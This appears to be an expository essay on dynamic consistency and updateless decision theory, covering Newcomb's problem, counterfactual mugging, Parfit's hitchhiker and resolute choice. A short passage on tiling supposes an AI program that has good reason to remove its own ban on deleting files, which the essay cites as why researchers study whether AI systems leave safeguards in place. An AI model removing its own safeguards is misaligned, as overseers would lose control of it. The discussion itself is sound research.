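# Dynamic Consistency and the Incentive to Self-Modify Toward Updateless Decision-Making

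## Decisions, updating and self-modification: the basic terms

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person or a computer program. Much of the theory deals with single choices, but agents also make plans, and they usually learn something before they reach the last step. An agent that revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and then chooses by the revised beliefs, will sometimes reject a plan it had judged best. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to commit itself to the plan in advance or, if it is a program with access to its own code, to rewrite the part that chooses. Updateless decision theories try to remove that reason by having the agent judge its choices using the beliefs it held before the evidence arrived.

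Philosophers study the wider problem under the name "dynamic choice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* explains that some situations and some patterns of preference can lead a person, through a series of decisions, to a result that defeats her own larger aims. Often the cause is a preference that changes over time, as when someone intends every evening to get up early but sleeps in every morning. The agents discussed below keep the same preferences throughout, but their knowledge changes, and so does what they can still affect.

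### A tree with two branches

A market trader has to choose between an outdoor pitch and a covered hall. A dry day outdoors is worth 10 to her, a wet day outdoors is worth 0, and the hall is worth 6 in any weather. These numbers are *utilities*, which measure how much she wants each outcome on a scale that lets her compare gambles by their averages. An option's *expected utility* is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. She prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

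Before setting up, she reads a forecast, which is either "rain" or "dry". She thinks the two forecasts are equally likely and expects either one to be right four times in five. This gives four possible cases: a rain forecast and rain (probability 0.4), a rain forecast and a dry day (0.1), a dry forecast and rain (0.1), and a dry forecast and a dry day (0.4). The probabilities she assigns to these cases before reading the forecast are her *prior*.

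The forecast splits the tree into two branches. Her *observation* is the forecast she reads, and her *action* is the pitch she then takes. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on the observation, and using them to choose. After a rain forecast, her probability of rain becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this step conditionalisation, the standard learning rule for Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities. A *conditional expectation* is the average utility under the new probabilities. The hall's is 6 after either forecast, while the outdoor pitch's is 0.2 × 10 = 2 after a rain forecast and 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a dry one.

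She could also decide the night before by choosing a *policy*, a function that assigns an action to every observation she might make. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call an observation paired with its assigned action a *policy-point*. They count memory as part of the observation, so an agent with different memories is at a different policy-point. With two observations and two actions, the trader has four policies, and she can score each using her prior.

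| Policy | After "rain" | After "dry" | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | hall | outdoors | 7 |
| Always the hall | hall | hall | 6 |
| Always outdoors | outdoors | outdoors | 5 |
| Defy the forecast | outdoors | hall | 4 |

The best policy is to follow the forecast, and it is also what she would do by updating on each branch and choosing there. This is no accident. The prior value of a policy is a sum with one term for each branch:

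P("rain") × E(utility | "rain", action there) + P("dry") × E(utility | "dry", action there)

Changing the action on one branch doesn't change the other branch's term, so taking the best action on each branch gives the best total. In ordinary problems, planning ahead and choosing after updating therefore lead to the same actions. This result relies on two conditions. The payoff on a branch must depend only on the action taken there, and the choice of policy must not change the probabilities of the branches. Either condition can fail when someone can predict the agent. In counterfactual mugging, the standard test case for updateless theories, a predictor pays the agent on one branch for what it would have done on the other.

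### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known decision problem involving a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows.

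| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To choose, the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the two usual ways to do this. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats "I take this action" as information. The agent conditions its probabilities on that sentence and picks the action with the highest conditional expected utility. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what the action causes. Formally, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links that lead into its own action, sets the action directly and traces the consequences.

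Suppose, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), that the predictor has been right about 90% of the people who took one box and 90% of those who took two. The evidential agent treats taking one box as evidence that the box contains $1,000,000. It therefore calculates an expected payoff of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for taking one box and 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 for taking both, so it takes one.

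The causal agent reasons that the money is already there or it isn't. Let q be its probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing it does now can change q, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent does that and usually leaves with $1,000.

That result does not settle which rule is better, because other cases count against the evidential agent. Yudkowsky describes one in which a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. An agent that declines the gum because chewing it would be evidence that it has the gene gives up this protection and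 gains nothing. Some defenders of EDT argue that their agent would also chew the gum. Defenders of CDT answer the complaint about Newcomb's problem by calling it an unusual case that rewards irrationality.

### Keeping to a plan

If the causal agent plans a day ahead, before the predictor has made its forecast, its best plan is to take one box, because a firm resolve to do so would cause the predictor to fill that box. When the agent faces the boxes a day later, it prefers to take both.

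An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, at each later choice, it still prefers what its best earlier plan prescribes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to choose it when the options were whole plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each point of choice. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he equates dynamic consistency with the claim that the choosable plans and the implementable plans are the same. One might expect this to hold for an agent whose basic desires stay fixed, who updates by conditionalisation, and who knows both of these facts and that it will choose rationally later. The trader meets those conditions, and she still prefers to follow her plan when the later choices come.

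It is disputed whether the causal agent has changed its mind about Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can say that the early resolve and the late choice are different acts with different effects, since only the early one puts money in the box, and that the agent prefers more money to less at both times. Yudkowsky replies that one-boxing has the same payoff whenever the agent decides on it, because the predictor foresees spontaneous one-boxers as well as resolved ones. He would count a difference in timing only if it affected the outcome, but he concedes that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree on exactly this point. The causal agent is dynamically inconsistent on the plain definition, which asks only whether an agent still prefers what its best plan prescribes.

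### What counts as self-modification

An agent that foresees such a failure may want to prevent it, so it matters what the agent can do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses the example of a traveller lost in the desert. A driver will take her to town if he is convinced that she will pay him on arrival.

If she follows CDT, she would gladly promise to pay, but nothing enforces the promise, and once in town she gains nothing by paying. She knows she will break her word, and a driver who can read her knows it too. A visible commitment would save her, but as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out, commitments are hard to obtain, and she may have to accept a penalty to have fewer options.

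*Self-modification* is an action that fixes or changes how the agent itself will choose later. The traveller's promise does not qualify, because it does neither. A deposit that she forfeits if she refuses to pay qualifies if it is large enough to settle her choice, and so does an edit to a program's own code. A purely mental resolution is a harder case, because it qualifies only if the agent cannot go back on it, as people can with ordinary good intentions. Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot reconsider, and he likens making one to pressing a button that locks in the choice.

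Demski and colleagues formalize self-modification by giving each self-modifying action a list of the policy-points it forces. Each policy-point specifies what the agent will now do at a particular observation. They also pair each self-modifying action with one that looks the same from outside but forces nothing. For example, if a robot modifies itself by altering its circuits with a soldering iron, the paired action is pretending to solder. This pairing separates the effect of the change itself from the effect of being seen to make it.

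### Rules that recommend themselves, and properties that last

An agent that can rewrite its own code can ask which decision rule it would be best to have. A decision rule has *reflective consistency* if an agent using it to answer that question would not choose to replace it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a causal agent that expects to meet Newcomb's problem and can either leave its rule alone or add an exception for that problem. Leaving the rule alone causes the predictor to leave the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Adding the exception causes the predictor to fill the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The rewrite is better by the causal agent's own standard, so CDT is reflectively inconsistent.

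On Yudkowsky's account, every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, since it wishes its future rule would make a different decision. But an agent can be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent. He imagines a superintelligence that threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, and that reads the agent's thoughts to check. The agent has a strong reason to rewrite itself, yet it has not gone back on any plan. Reflective consistency also proves little by itself, because an agent that valued its present way of thinking above any sum of money would never want to change, however badly it did.

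Decision theorists disagree about how much a failure of reflective consistency should count against a rule. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, starts from the expectation that the correct theory would endorse its own use. A causal theorist can reject that premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. On that view, a causal theorist can advise people to become one-boxers without conceding that CDT is wrong.

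*Tiling*, named for the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor, is a broader term. Demski and colleagues say that a set of an agent's properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them over time. They divide an agent into moments, one for each decision, and say that an earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. This trust always depends on which modifications are available.

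Properties other than decision rules can also tile or fail to tile. For example, a program that maximises expected utility might also have a ban on deleting files. It might have no reason to give up maximising but an excellent reason to remove the ban. Its decision rule would then be reflectively consistent, because it recommends itself, but the ban would not tile. Demski and colleagues study the subject because of this possibility. They want to know when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place.

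### The updateless idea

In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent has no need to bind itself, because it takes one box anyway. It does benefit from binding itself when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million is choosing between a sure $1,000,000 and a sure $1,001,000, so evidential and causal agents alike take both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the expected winnings of either agent as $11,000, or $990,010 if it can bind itself beforehand to take only the second box whenever that box is full. The figures fit a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Both agents would accept the binding. The evidential agent does badly without it because it updates. Once it has seen the money, its choice gives no further evidence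 about whether the money is there.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is a family of rules that evaluate responses to observations by the prior rather than the posterior. Wei Dai described the first of them in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He wrote it because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish his own "timeless" theory. Within days, Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of the theory Dai had been trying to reconstruct.

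Three questions apply to any decision rule, updateless or not, and each depends on the answer to the one before. Does an agent that follows the rule keep to its plan? If not, what would it change about itself? Would the changed agent want to change again?

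## How to test whether an agent will keep to its own plan

Anyone who knows the decision problem, the agent's prior and its decision rule can work out on paper whether the agent is dynamically consistent. The test has four steps.

1. List the *choice points*, which are the observations at which the agent may have to act. Then write down every course of events the problem allows, with its probability and its utility. Include those in which the agent does nothing.
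2. Score each policy by the prior and find the best one.
3. At each choice point, update the prior on the observation and work out which action the agent's rule then selects.
4. Compare that action with the one the best policy assigns to the same observation.

The agent fails if, at any choice point, it strictly prefers an action other than the one it planned. Indifference is not a failure, because an indifferent agent can still follow its plan. The Alignment Forum's entry on updateless decision theory puts this criterion in terms of commitment, calling an agent inconsistent if it would ever strictly prefer to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

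The market trader passes because she follows the forecast both when she plans and when she chooses. But suppose she distrusts good news, and after a dry forecast she keeps her probability of a dry day at her prior of 0.5. She then values the outdoor pitch at 5 and the hall at 6, so she takes the hall, against her own plan. By her prior, this habit lowers her expected utility from 7 to 6. She fails because she does not update by conditionalisation. Doing so would fix the problem, but other agents fail the test even though they update correctly.

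### Why an ordinary planner passes

Take a problem in which the agent makes one observation and then acts once. For a policy π, let p(o | π) be the probability of making observation o, and let E(u | o, π) be the expected utility after making it. The value of the policy by the prior is

E(u | π) = Σ p(o | π) × E(u | o, π)

where the sum runs over all the observations. This equation holds for every policy in every such problem, since it only splits an average into groups. The two conditions that the trader's problem met make it simpler:

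- The policy does not change the probability of any observation, so p(o | π) = p(o).
- The payoff after an observation depends on the action taken there, and not on the actions the policy assigns to other observations, so E(u | o, π) = E(u | o, π(o)).

If both hold, the value of the policy becomes

E(u | π) = Σ p(o) × E(u | o, π(o))

As with the trader's two branches, each action now appears in only one term, where p(o) is a fixed multiplier. The best policy therefore consists of the actions the agent picks after updating, so the agent passes the test. Observations with a prior probability of zero add nothing to the sum, so the prior gives no reason to prefer one action over another after those observations.

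You can also check a single branch. Demski and colleagues use the same sum to conclude that an updateless agent acts on a branch just as an updating agent would, provided that its action there has a negligible effect on the expected utility of the other branches and on the probabilities of all the branches.

In 1976, Peter M. Brown published a related theorem that no updating rule has a higher expected utility, by the prior, than conditionalisation. An updating rule here is any function that takes the agent's old probabilities and a piece of evidence and returns new probabilities, on which the agent then acts. Pettigrew (2012) sets out the proof in *Bayesian epistemology III*. It compares the rules one piece of evidence at a time and adds up the results, much as in the argument above. The distrustful trader's rule has a lower expected utility, by the prior, than conditionalisation.

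Both conditions are built into the theorem's notation. Utility depends only on the world and the action the agent takes on the evidence it receives there, not on what it would have done on different evidence. The probability of each world is the same whichever rule the agent adopts. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a world in which someone rewards the agent for how it would have responded to evidence it never received, or decides what evidence it will receive by predicting its response.

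An agent's early actions can change what it observes later. A trader who rents a warehouse in spring will face different choices in summer than if she had not, but this alone does not make her inconsistent. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, explains that an agent can solve such a problem by working backwards from the last move if it forgets nothing and faces only chance events and its own moves. This works because the last action cannot affect whether the agent reaches the last choice point, which chance and the earlier moves have already settled.

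In a longer problem, then, the test at each choice point is whether the action there could change the probability of reaching that point, or the payoff of any course of events that bypasses it. A predictor can cause either. Forgetting can also cause trouble. For example, a driver may pass two identical junctions and be unable to tell which one he has reached. If he turns off at the first, he never sees the second, so his action affects how often he makes the observation he is responding to.

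### A payoff that depends on another branch

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem that breaks the second condition. Demski and colleagues use a version with smaller stakes. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to it.

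| Policy | Heads: Omega asks for $10 | Tails: Omega only predicts | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The only choice point comes when the agent has seen heads and Omega asks for the money. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, so the best policy is to pay. After the agent updates on heads, tails has a probability of zero, so paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, so they fail the test.

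The first condition holds here because the coin is fair whatever the agent's policy. The second fails because the expected utility after tails is $100 under one policy and $0 under the other, although the agent does nothing on tails under either. The action on heads therefore appears in two terms of the sum, but an agent that has updated on heads considers only one of them.

In Nesov's original version, Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior. He added several stipulations to rule out easy answers. Omega is completely honest, and the agent will never meet it again. The coin is deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying as a way to help copies of itself in parallel worlds where the coin landed heads. The agent learns of the game only after the toss, too late to sign a contract that would penalise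 it for refusing.

Because of that last stipulation, the "earlier plan" in this test may be one the agent never made, namely the policy it would have ranked first if it had considered the choice before the toss. One reader of Nesov's post objected that the coin had already landed against him, so paying could no longer raise his chance of receiving anything. Another replied that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. The test doesn't settle that argument. It shows only that an agent who refuses is going against the policy it would have ranked first before the toss.

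A third reader offered a more everyday version. A lottery sells tickets for $100 each, with a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets are left. You are away from home, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for his $100. Whether refusing is inconsistent depends on whether Bob buys only for people he expects to repay him, which the story doesn't specify. If he would have bought the ticket and handed over any prize regardless of what he thought of you, a plan to repay him after a loss is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth $5,000. A purely selfish person who refuses is then keeping to the best plan. But if Bob buys tickets only for people he correctly expects to repay him, a plan to refuse is worth nothing, and refusing after the loss fails the test.

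For a causal agent, the result also depends on when it ranks the policies. The Alignment Forum's entry treats Omega as copying the agent at some moment, for example by scanning it in detail to simulate it. Before the scan, a causal agent regards the simulation as an effect of its policy and ranks paying first. After the scan, but before it sees the coin, it takes Omega's prediction as fixed. Paying then has an expected cost of $5 and no benefit, so the agent ranks refusing first and keeps to that ranking when it later refuses. An evidential agent ranks paying first at both moments, provided it treats its own choice as evidence about the simulation. A tester therefore has to specify when the agent ranks its policies. The table above assumes it does so before the scan.

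This analysis assumes that the agent is sure it isn't the simulated copy. If it thinks it might be the copy, then paying might cause Omega to hand over the $100, so either kind of agent can have a reason to pay even after seeing heads.

### A choice that affects whether the agent gets to make it

The traveller lost in the desert comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, and decision theorists call the problem Parfit's hitchhiker. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a LessWrong wiki page, quotes a version in which the traveller and driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, who is extremely good at reading faces. As before, he will rescue her only if he expects her to pay, and she would pay only after being rescued.

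The Alignment Forum's page on the problem sets the payment at $1,000 and values the traveller's life at $1,000,000. If the driver judges people correctly nine times in ten, he rescues 90% of those who would pay and 10% of those who wouldn't.

| Policy | Chance of reaching town | Value once in town | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | 0.9 | $999,000 | $899,100 |
| Refuse in town | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

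The only choice point is in town. Paying is the best policy by the prior, but a traveller who has arrived and updated compares $999,000 if she pays with $1,000,000 if she doesn't, and keeps her money. This time the second condition holds, since being left in the desert is worth nothing to her under either policy. The first condition fails, because paying in town rather than refusing raises the probability of getting there from 0.1 to 0.9.

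Paying is the better policy even if the driver's judgment is only very slightly better than guessing. If he judges correctly with probability r, paying is better whenever r × $999,000 is greater than (1 − r) × $1,000,000, which is true for any r above about 0.50025.

Evidential agents fail here, as causal agents do, for the same reason they fail the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Once the traveller is in town, she already knows that the driver rescued her, so nothing she does now is evidence about that.

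### Failures that need no predictor

An agent can also fail the test when nobody predicts it and it learns nothing new, because its preferences shift with time. (Preferences that do not follow expected utility are another source of failure.) The standard example of shifting preferences is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and then more and more slowly. Suppose an agent assigns the value A / (1 + t) to a sum A that it will receive in t weeks, and can choose either $100 or $180 one week later.

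| When the $100 is due | Value of $100 | Value of $180 a week later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 / 1 = 100 | 180 / 2 = 90 | $100 |
| In 52 weeks | 100 / 53 ≈ 1.89 | 180 / 54 ≈ 3.33 | $180 |

A year ahead, the agent's best plan is to wait for the $180, but when the $100 falls due, it takes that instead. The two options are equal in value when t is 0.25, which is 42 hours before the $100 falls due, so the agent would keep to its plan for almost the whole year and then abandon it.

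Both conditions from the derivation hold in this example, but the derivation also took for granted that the agent uses the same utility function when it plans as when it acts. That assumption fails here because a hyperbolic discounter ranks the same two payments using different weights at the two times.

*Exponential discounting* avoids the reversal, even if the agent is very impatient. The agent values the sum at A × k^t, where k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It prefers the $180 if 180 × k^(t+1) is greater than 100 × k^t. Dividing both sides by k^t leaves 180 × k > 100, which doesn't depend on t. So the agent prefers the $180 if k is above 5/9 and the $100 if k is below 5/9, however close the dates are.

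The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person's best plan stays the best one as time passes only if the person discounts the future at a constant rate, at least when the discount depends only on how far away a date is. He considered a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period, and he assumed no risk, so the person's expectations always prove correct. The best plan spreads the stock so that a little extra consumption has the same discounted value at every date. How much the person sets aside for one future date rather than another therefore depends on the ratio of the discount weights on those dates. For the plan to remain the best one, that ratio must not change as both dates come nearer, and only a constant discount rate keeps it fixed. With any other pattern of weights, Strotz concluded, the person's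 best plan today is generally one that he will not follow.

Strotz distinguished how far away a date is from the date itself. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. If he cares only about the date, the weight he gives it stays the same all year and he remains consistent. He becomes inconsistent if the weight grows because the day is getting closer.

Exponential discounting prevents only this kind of failure. An agent that discounts at a constant rate, or doesn't discount at all, will still refuse to pay Omega if it updates on the result of the coin flip.

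### Common errors in applying the test

The test compares the agent's later choice with the action its policy assigns to what it has observed, not with the action it most expected to take. If the trader hopes for the outdoor pitch but chooses the hall after a rain forecast, she has not changed her plan, because her policy already assigned the hall to that forecast.

A tester can also make the mistake of omitting a branch where the agent makes no choice and is only predicted. In counterfactual mugging, the agent has nothing to decide on tails, so tails does not appear in the list of choice points. If the tester also omits tails from the expected-value calculation, paying looks like a loss both before and after the toss, and an agent that refuses appears consistent. According to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent can ignore a part of the world if it never has to respond to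 its present observation there and that part is logically independent of its answer. The tails branch fails the second condition, because Omega's payment there depends on the agent's answer on heads.

In the hitchhiker problem, a tester might skip the choice of whether to pay the driver in town because the agent would never reach it. If the driver predicts perfectly, a traveller who would refuse to pay is left to die in the desert. She never breaks a plan, so a tester who looked only at her conduct would find no fault. In step 3, the tester asks what she would do if she did reach town, and counts her refusal to pay against her.

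The tester must also score all the plans by the same prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post, raises the question of where the 0.5 in the mugging calculation comes from. It is the probability the agent assigns when it knows the rules of the game but not how the coin has landed. A prior may need to cover more than the coin. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who rewards exactly those people who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent stands before a closed box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega's reward is also $100. A policy of paying Omega is worth $45 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $100 × p. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%, the threshold another reader calculated for stakes in the same proportion.

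Let p be 0.4. Before the box opens, paying is worth $27 and refusing is worth $40, so an agent that refuses Omega is keeping to its best plan. After Omega has stepped out, but before the toss, paying is worth $45 and refusing is worth nothing, so the best plan is to pay. Each pair of values tests the agent against its best plan at that moment. A tester who compares the later $45 with the earlier $40 would wrongly conclude that, before the box opens, the agent should plan to pay.

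Scoring a plan can also go wrong when the agent has beliefs about its own choices. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adapts an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which a predictor puts $100 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The other box is empty. The agent may take one box, take both, or toss a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. The agent must then bet on whether the predictor was right, before learning what the opaque box contains. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

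The tester has to score each plan on the supposition that the agent follows it. Otherwise, an agent that is sure it will take one box would give the highest score to taking both and betting on "wrong", which seems to be worth $175. But if the agent carried out that plan, the predictor would have foreseen it, the box would be empty, and the agent would lose $25.

The same example shows that an agent can fail the test without ending up worse off. Schwarz discusses a version of CDT that accepts an option only if it still looks best once the agent expects to take it, and that picks the most favourable option if several qualify. Among whole plans, only tossing the coin and betting on "wrong" qualifies, and it is worth $75 on average. An agent that makes the choices one at a time can depart from this plan at the first step by settling on one box, then bet on "right" and get $125. Schwarz concludes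 that this agent should not bind its later choices at the start, even if it could.

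## What an agent can do when its plan and its later choice disagree

An agent that expects to abandon its best plan can ignore the problem (usually called naive choice), plan around its later choice (sophisticated choice), restrict its later options in advance (binding), or carry out the plan regardless (resolute choice). Much of the literature on these responses concerns agents whose preferences depart from expected utility. Their plans and later choices can conflict even when no predictor is involved.

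### A lottery with a choice in the middle

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) gives a small example of this kind, based on the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, and a player's prize depends on which ball comes out. Before the draw, she picks one of two options.

- "Safe" pays $0.9 million on balls 1 to 11 and $1 million on balls 12 to 100.
- "Continue" pays $1 million on balls 12 to 100. On balls 1 to 11, she learns only that the ball is in that range, and she chooses again. She can take $1 million for certain, or gamble on $5 million, which she wins unless the ball is number 1. If it is, she gets nothing.

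Suppose a player's utilities are 0 for nothing, 97 for $0.9 million, 100 for $1 million and 200 for $5 million. She is more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser. To value a lottery, she starts with the utility of its worst prize. For each better prize, she then adds the increase in utility over the prize just below it, multiplied by the *square* of her probability of getting that prize or a better one. Economists call this rule rank-dependent because the weight on a prize depends on its rank among the others.

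| Plan | Calculation before the draw | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, then take the million | $1 million whatever happens | 100 |
| Safe | 97 + 3 × 0.89² | 99.38 |
| Continue, then gamble | 100 × 0.99² + 100 × 0.10² | 99.01 |

Her best plan is to continue and then take the million. But if she learns that the ball is between 1 and 11, the gamble gives her $5 million with probability 10/11, which she values at 200 × (10/11)² = 165.3. She still values the certain million at 100, so she now prefers to gamble.

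She reverses her choice because she squares probabilities. Before the draw, the gamble would lower her chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which subtracts almost two points, while the 10% chance of something better adds only one. After the news, she no longer has a near-certainty that the gamble could reduce.

### The four responses

A *naive* player picks the best plan without asking whether she will follow it. She continues, intending to take the million, but gambles when the time comes, so her actions match the plan she ranked last.

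A *sophisticated* player predicts that she would gamble, so she rules out the plan she would not follow, compares 99.38 with 99.01, and picks safe. Economists call this consistent planning, one of the two remedies Strotz proposed for his inconsistent consumer. It avoids the naive player's surprise, but safe pays less than "continue, then take the million" on eleven of the balls and no more on any other. Only her own later preference stops her from following that better plan.

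She may also refuse free information. If she could choose before hearing anything about the ball, she would take the million over the gamble, so she has a reason not to listen. Siniscalchi argues that this behaviour makes sense if she has preferences over decision trees as well as prizes. She prefers a tree that leaves her only the million at the second choice to one that leaves her only the gamble, but she is indifferent between the tree with only the gamble and the tree with both. From these preferences, an observer can infer that she expects to gamble, without treating her as a series of separate selves.

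How well sophistication works depends on what the agent expects of its later choices. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a LessWrong post, imagines a man called Dean who wants to be hard-working but stays up late every night because he doubts that he would work hard the next day even if he rested. The post calls an agent locally rational if its action at each moment is best given what it expects to do later. It gives a formal example in which these expectations are all correct and the agent still does badly. The agent fails because it does not trust its later selves, even though they share its goal.

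*Binding*, Strotz's other remedy, restricts the later choice. Our player might irrevocably instruct the organiser to give her the million on balls 1 to 11. If her utility rises linearly between $0.9 million and $1 million, she would pay up to about $20,800 for this, the fee at which the bound plan is worth no more to her than the safe option.

A *resolute* player continues and then takes the million because that was her plan. She gets the full value of 100 and pays no fee, but at the second choice she has to turn down a gamble she would otherwise value at 165.3.

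| Response | Before the draw | If the ball is 1 to 11 | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continue | Gamble | 99.01 |
| Sophisticated | Safe | No choice to make | 99.38 |
| Binding | Continue, with an instruction | The million | 100, less the fee |
| Resolute | Continue | The million | 100 |

People sometimes describe resolute choice as a kind of binding. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes an agent with an extra option, such as the organiser's instruction, from an agent with extra willpower. An agent that follows standard decision theory at every step benefits from the extra option but not from willpower, because it would stop following the theory if it carried out a plan that the theory later forbids.

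### Hammond, Machina and McClennen

The economist Peter Hammond argued that the player's preferences are at fault. He assumed that a choice should depend only on the consequences still open to the agent, a premise he called consequentialism. By the second choice, balls 12 to 100 have been ruled out, so what they would have paid shouldn't matter.

Suppose balls 12 to 100 had paid nothing. Before the draw, continuing and gambling would be worth 200 × 0.10² = 2, and continuing and taking the million would be worth 100 × 0.11² = 1.21. The player would plan to gamble and would keep to her plan. Her plan therefore depends on the prize for balls 12 to 100, but under consequentialism her later choice cannot. If the two must always agree, her plan cannot depend on that prize either. Siniscalchi derives the same result for a similar tree. This result is an instance of the *sure-thing principle*, the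 principle that a prize two plans share in some event should not affect how the agent ranks them.

Expected utility satisfies this principle, because the 89 shared balls add the same amount to both plans. An expected-utility maximiser with the player's utilities values gambling at 109 and taking the million at 100. If the 89 balls pay nothing, the values are 20 and 11. The maximiser therefore plans to gamble in both cases, and gambles when the time comes to choose.

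Hammond's argument needs more than one premise to derive all of expected utility theory. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, separates the requirements on sequences of choices that support independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, from those that support a consistent ordering of the options. Someone could accept one set of requirements and reject the other.

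Mark Machina, another economist, replied in 1989 that the argument assumes its conclusion. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his complaint that Hammond's consequentialism is a sequential version of the separability that people with such preferences reject. Our player cares about the lottery as a whole. On Machina's view, she can still do so after some of its possible outcomes have been ruled out, because she bore the risk of them. At the second choice she compares 100 with 99.01, as she did before the draw, and takes the million without feeling conflicted or needing willpower.

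The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His player also takes the million, but she does so because she adopted a plan that calls for it. Writers often group the two views together because, under both, the later choice agrees with the plan.

Machina's and McClennen's arguments have different implications if the player never made a plan. Suppose a friend picked "continue" for her, and she first hears about the game when the ball is known to be between 1 and 11. Machina's reason for taking the million still applies, because she bore the same risk, but McClennen's doesn't, so on his view she is free to gamble. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent also learns of the game too late to have planned for it, so a defence of paying that relies on an actual earlier resolution does not cover that case.

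A player who counts risks that never materialized may also have to consider choices she never got to make. Suppose balls 12 to 100 had led to a further decision. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* contrasts two ways to treat that decision. Under "committed" updating, she treats her choice on that branch as fixed, whereas under "strategic" updating she keeps it open while making her present decision.

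### Losses the agent can see coming

The usual case against an inconsistent agent is that it can lose money for certain. Before the draw, the naive player holding a ticket for "continue, then gamble" will pay $1,000 to exchange it for a ticket that gives her the million instead. If the ball is between 1 and 11, she will pay another $1,000 to change back, which leaves her $2,000 poorer than if she had kept her first ticket. On any other ball she is $1,000 poorer, because both tickets then pay the same. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz describes the general argument that anyone who violates the axioms of expected utility is disposed to make some sequence of choices that guarantees a worse result than another available sequence.

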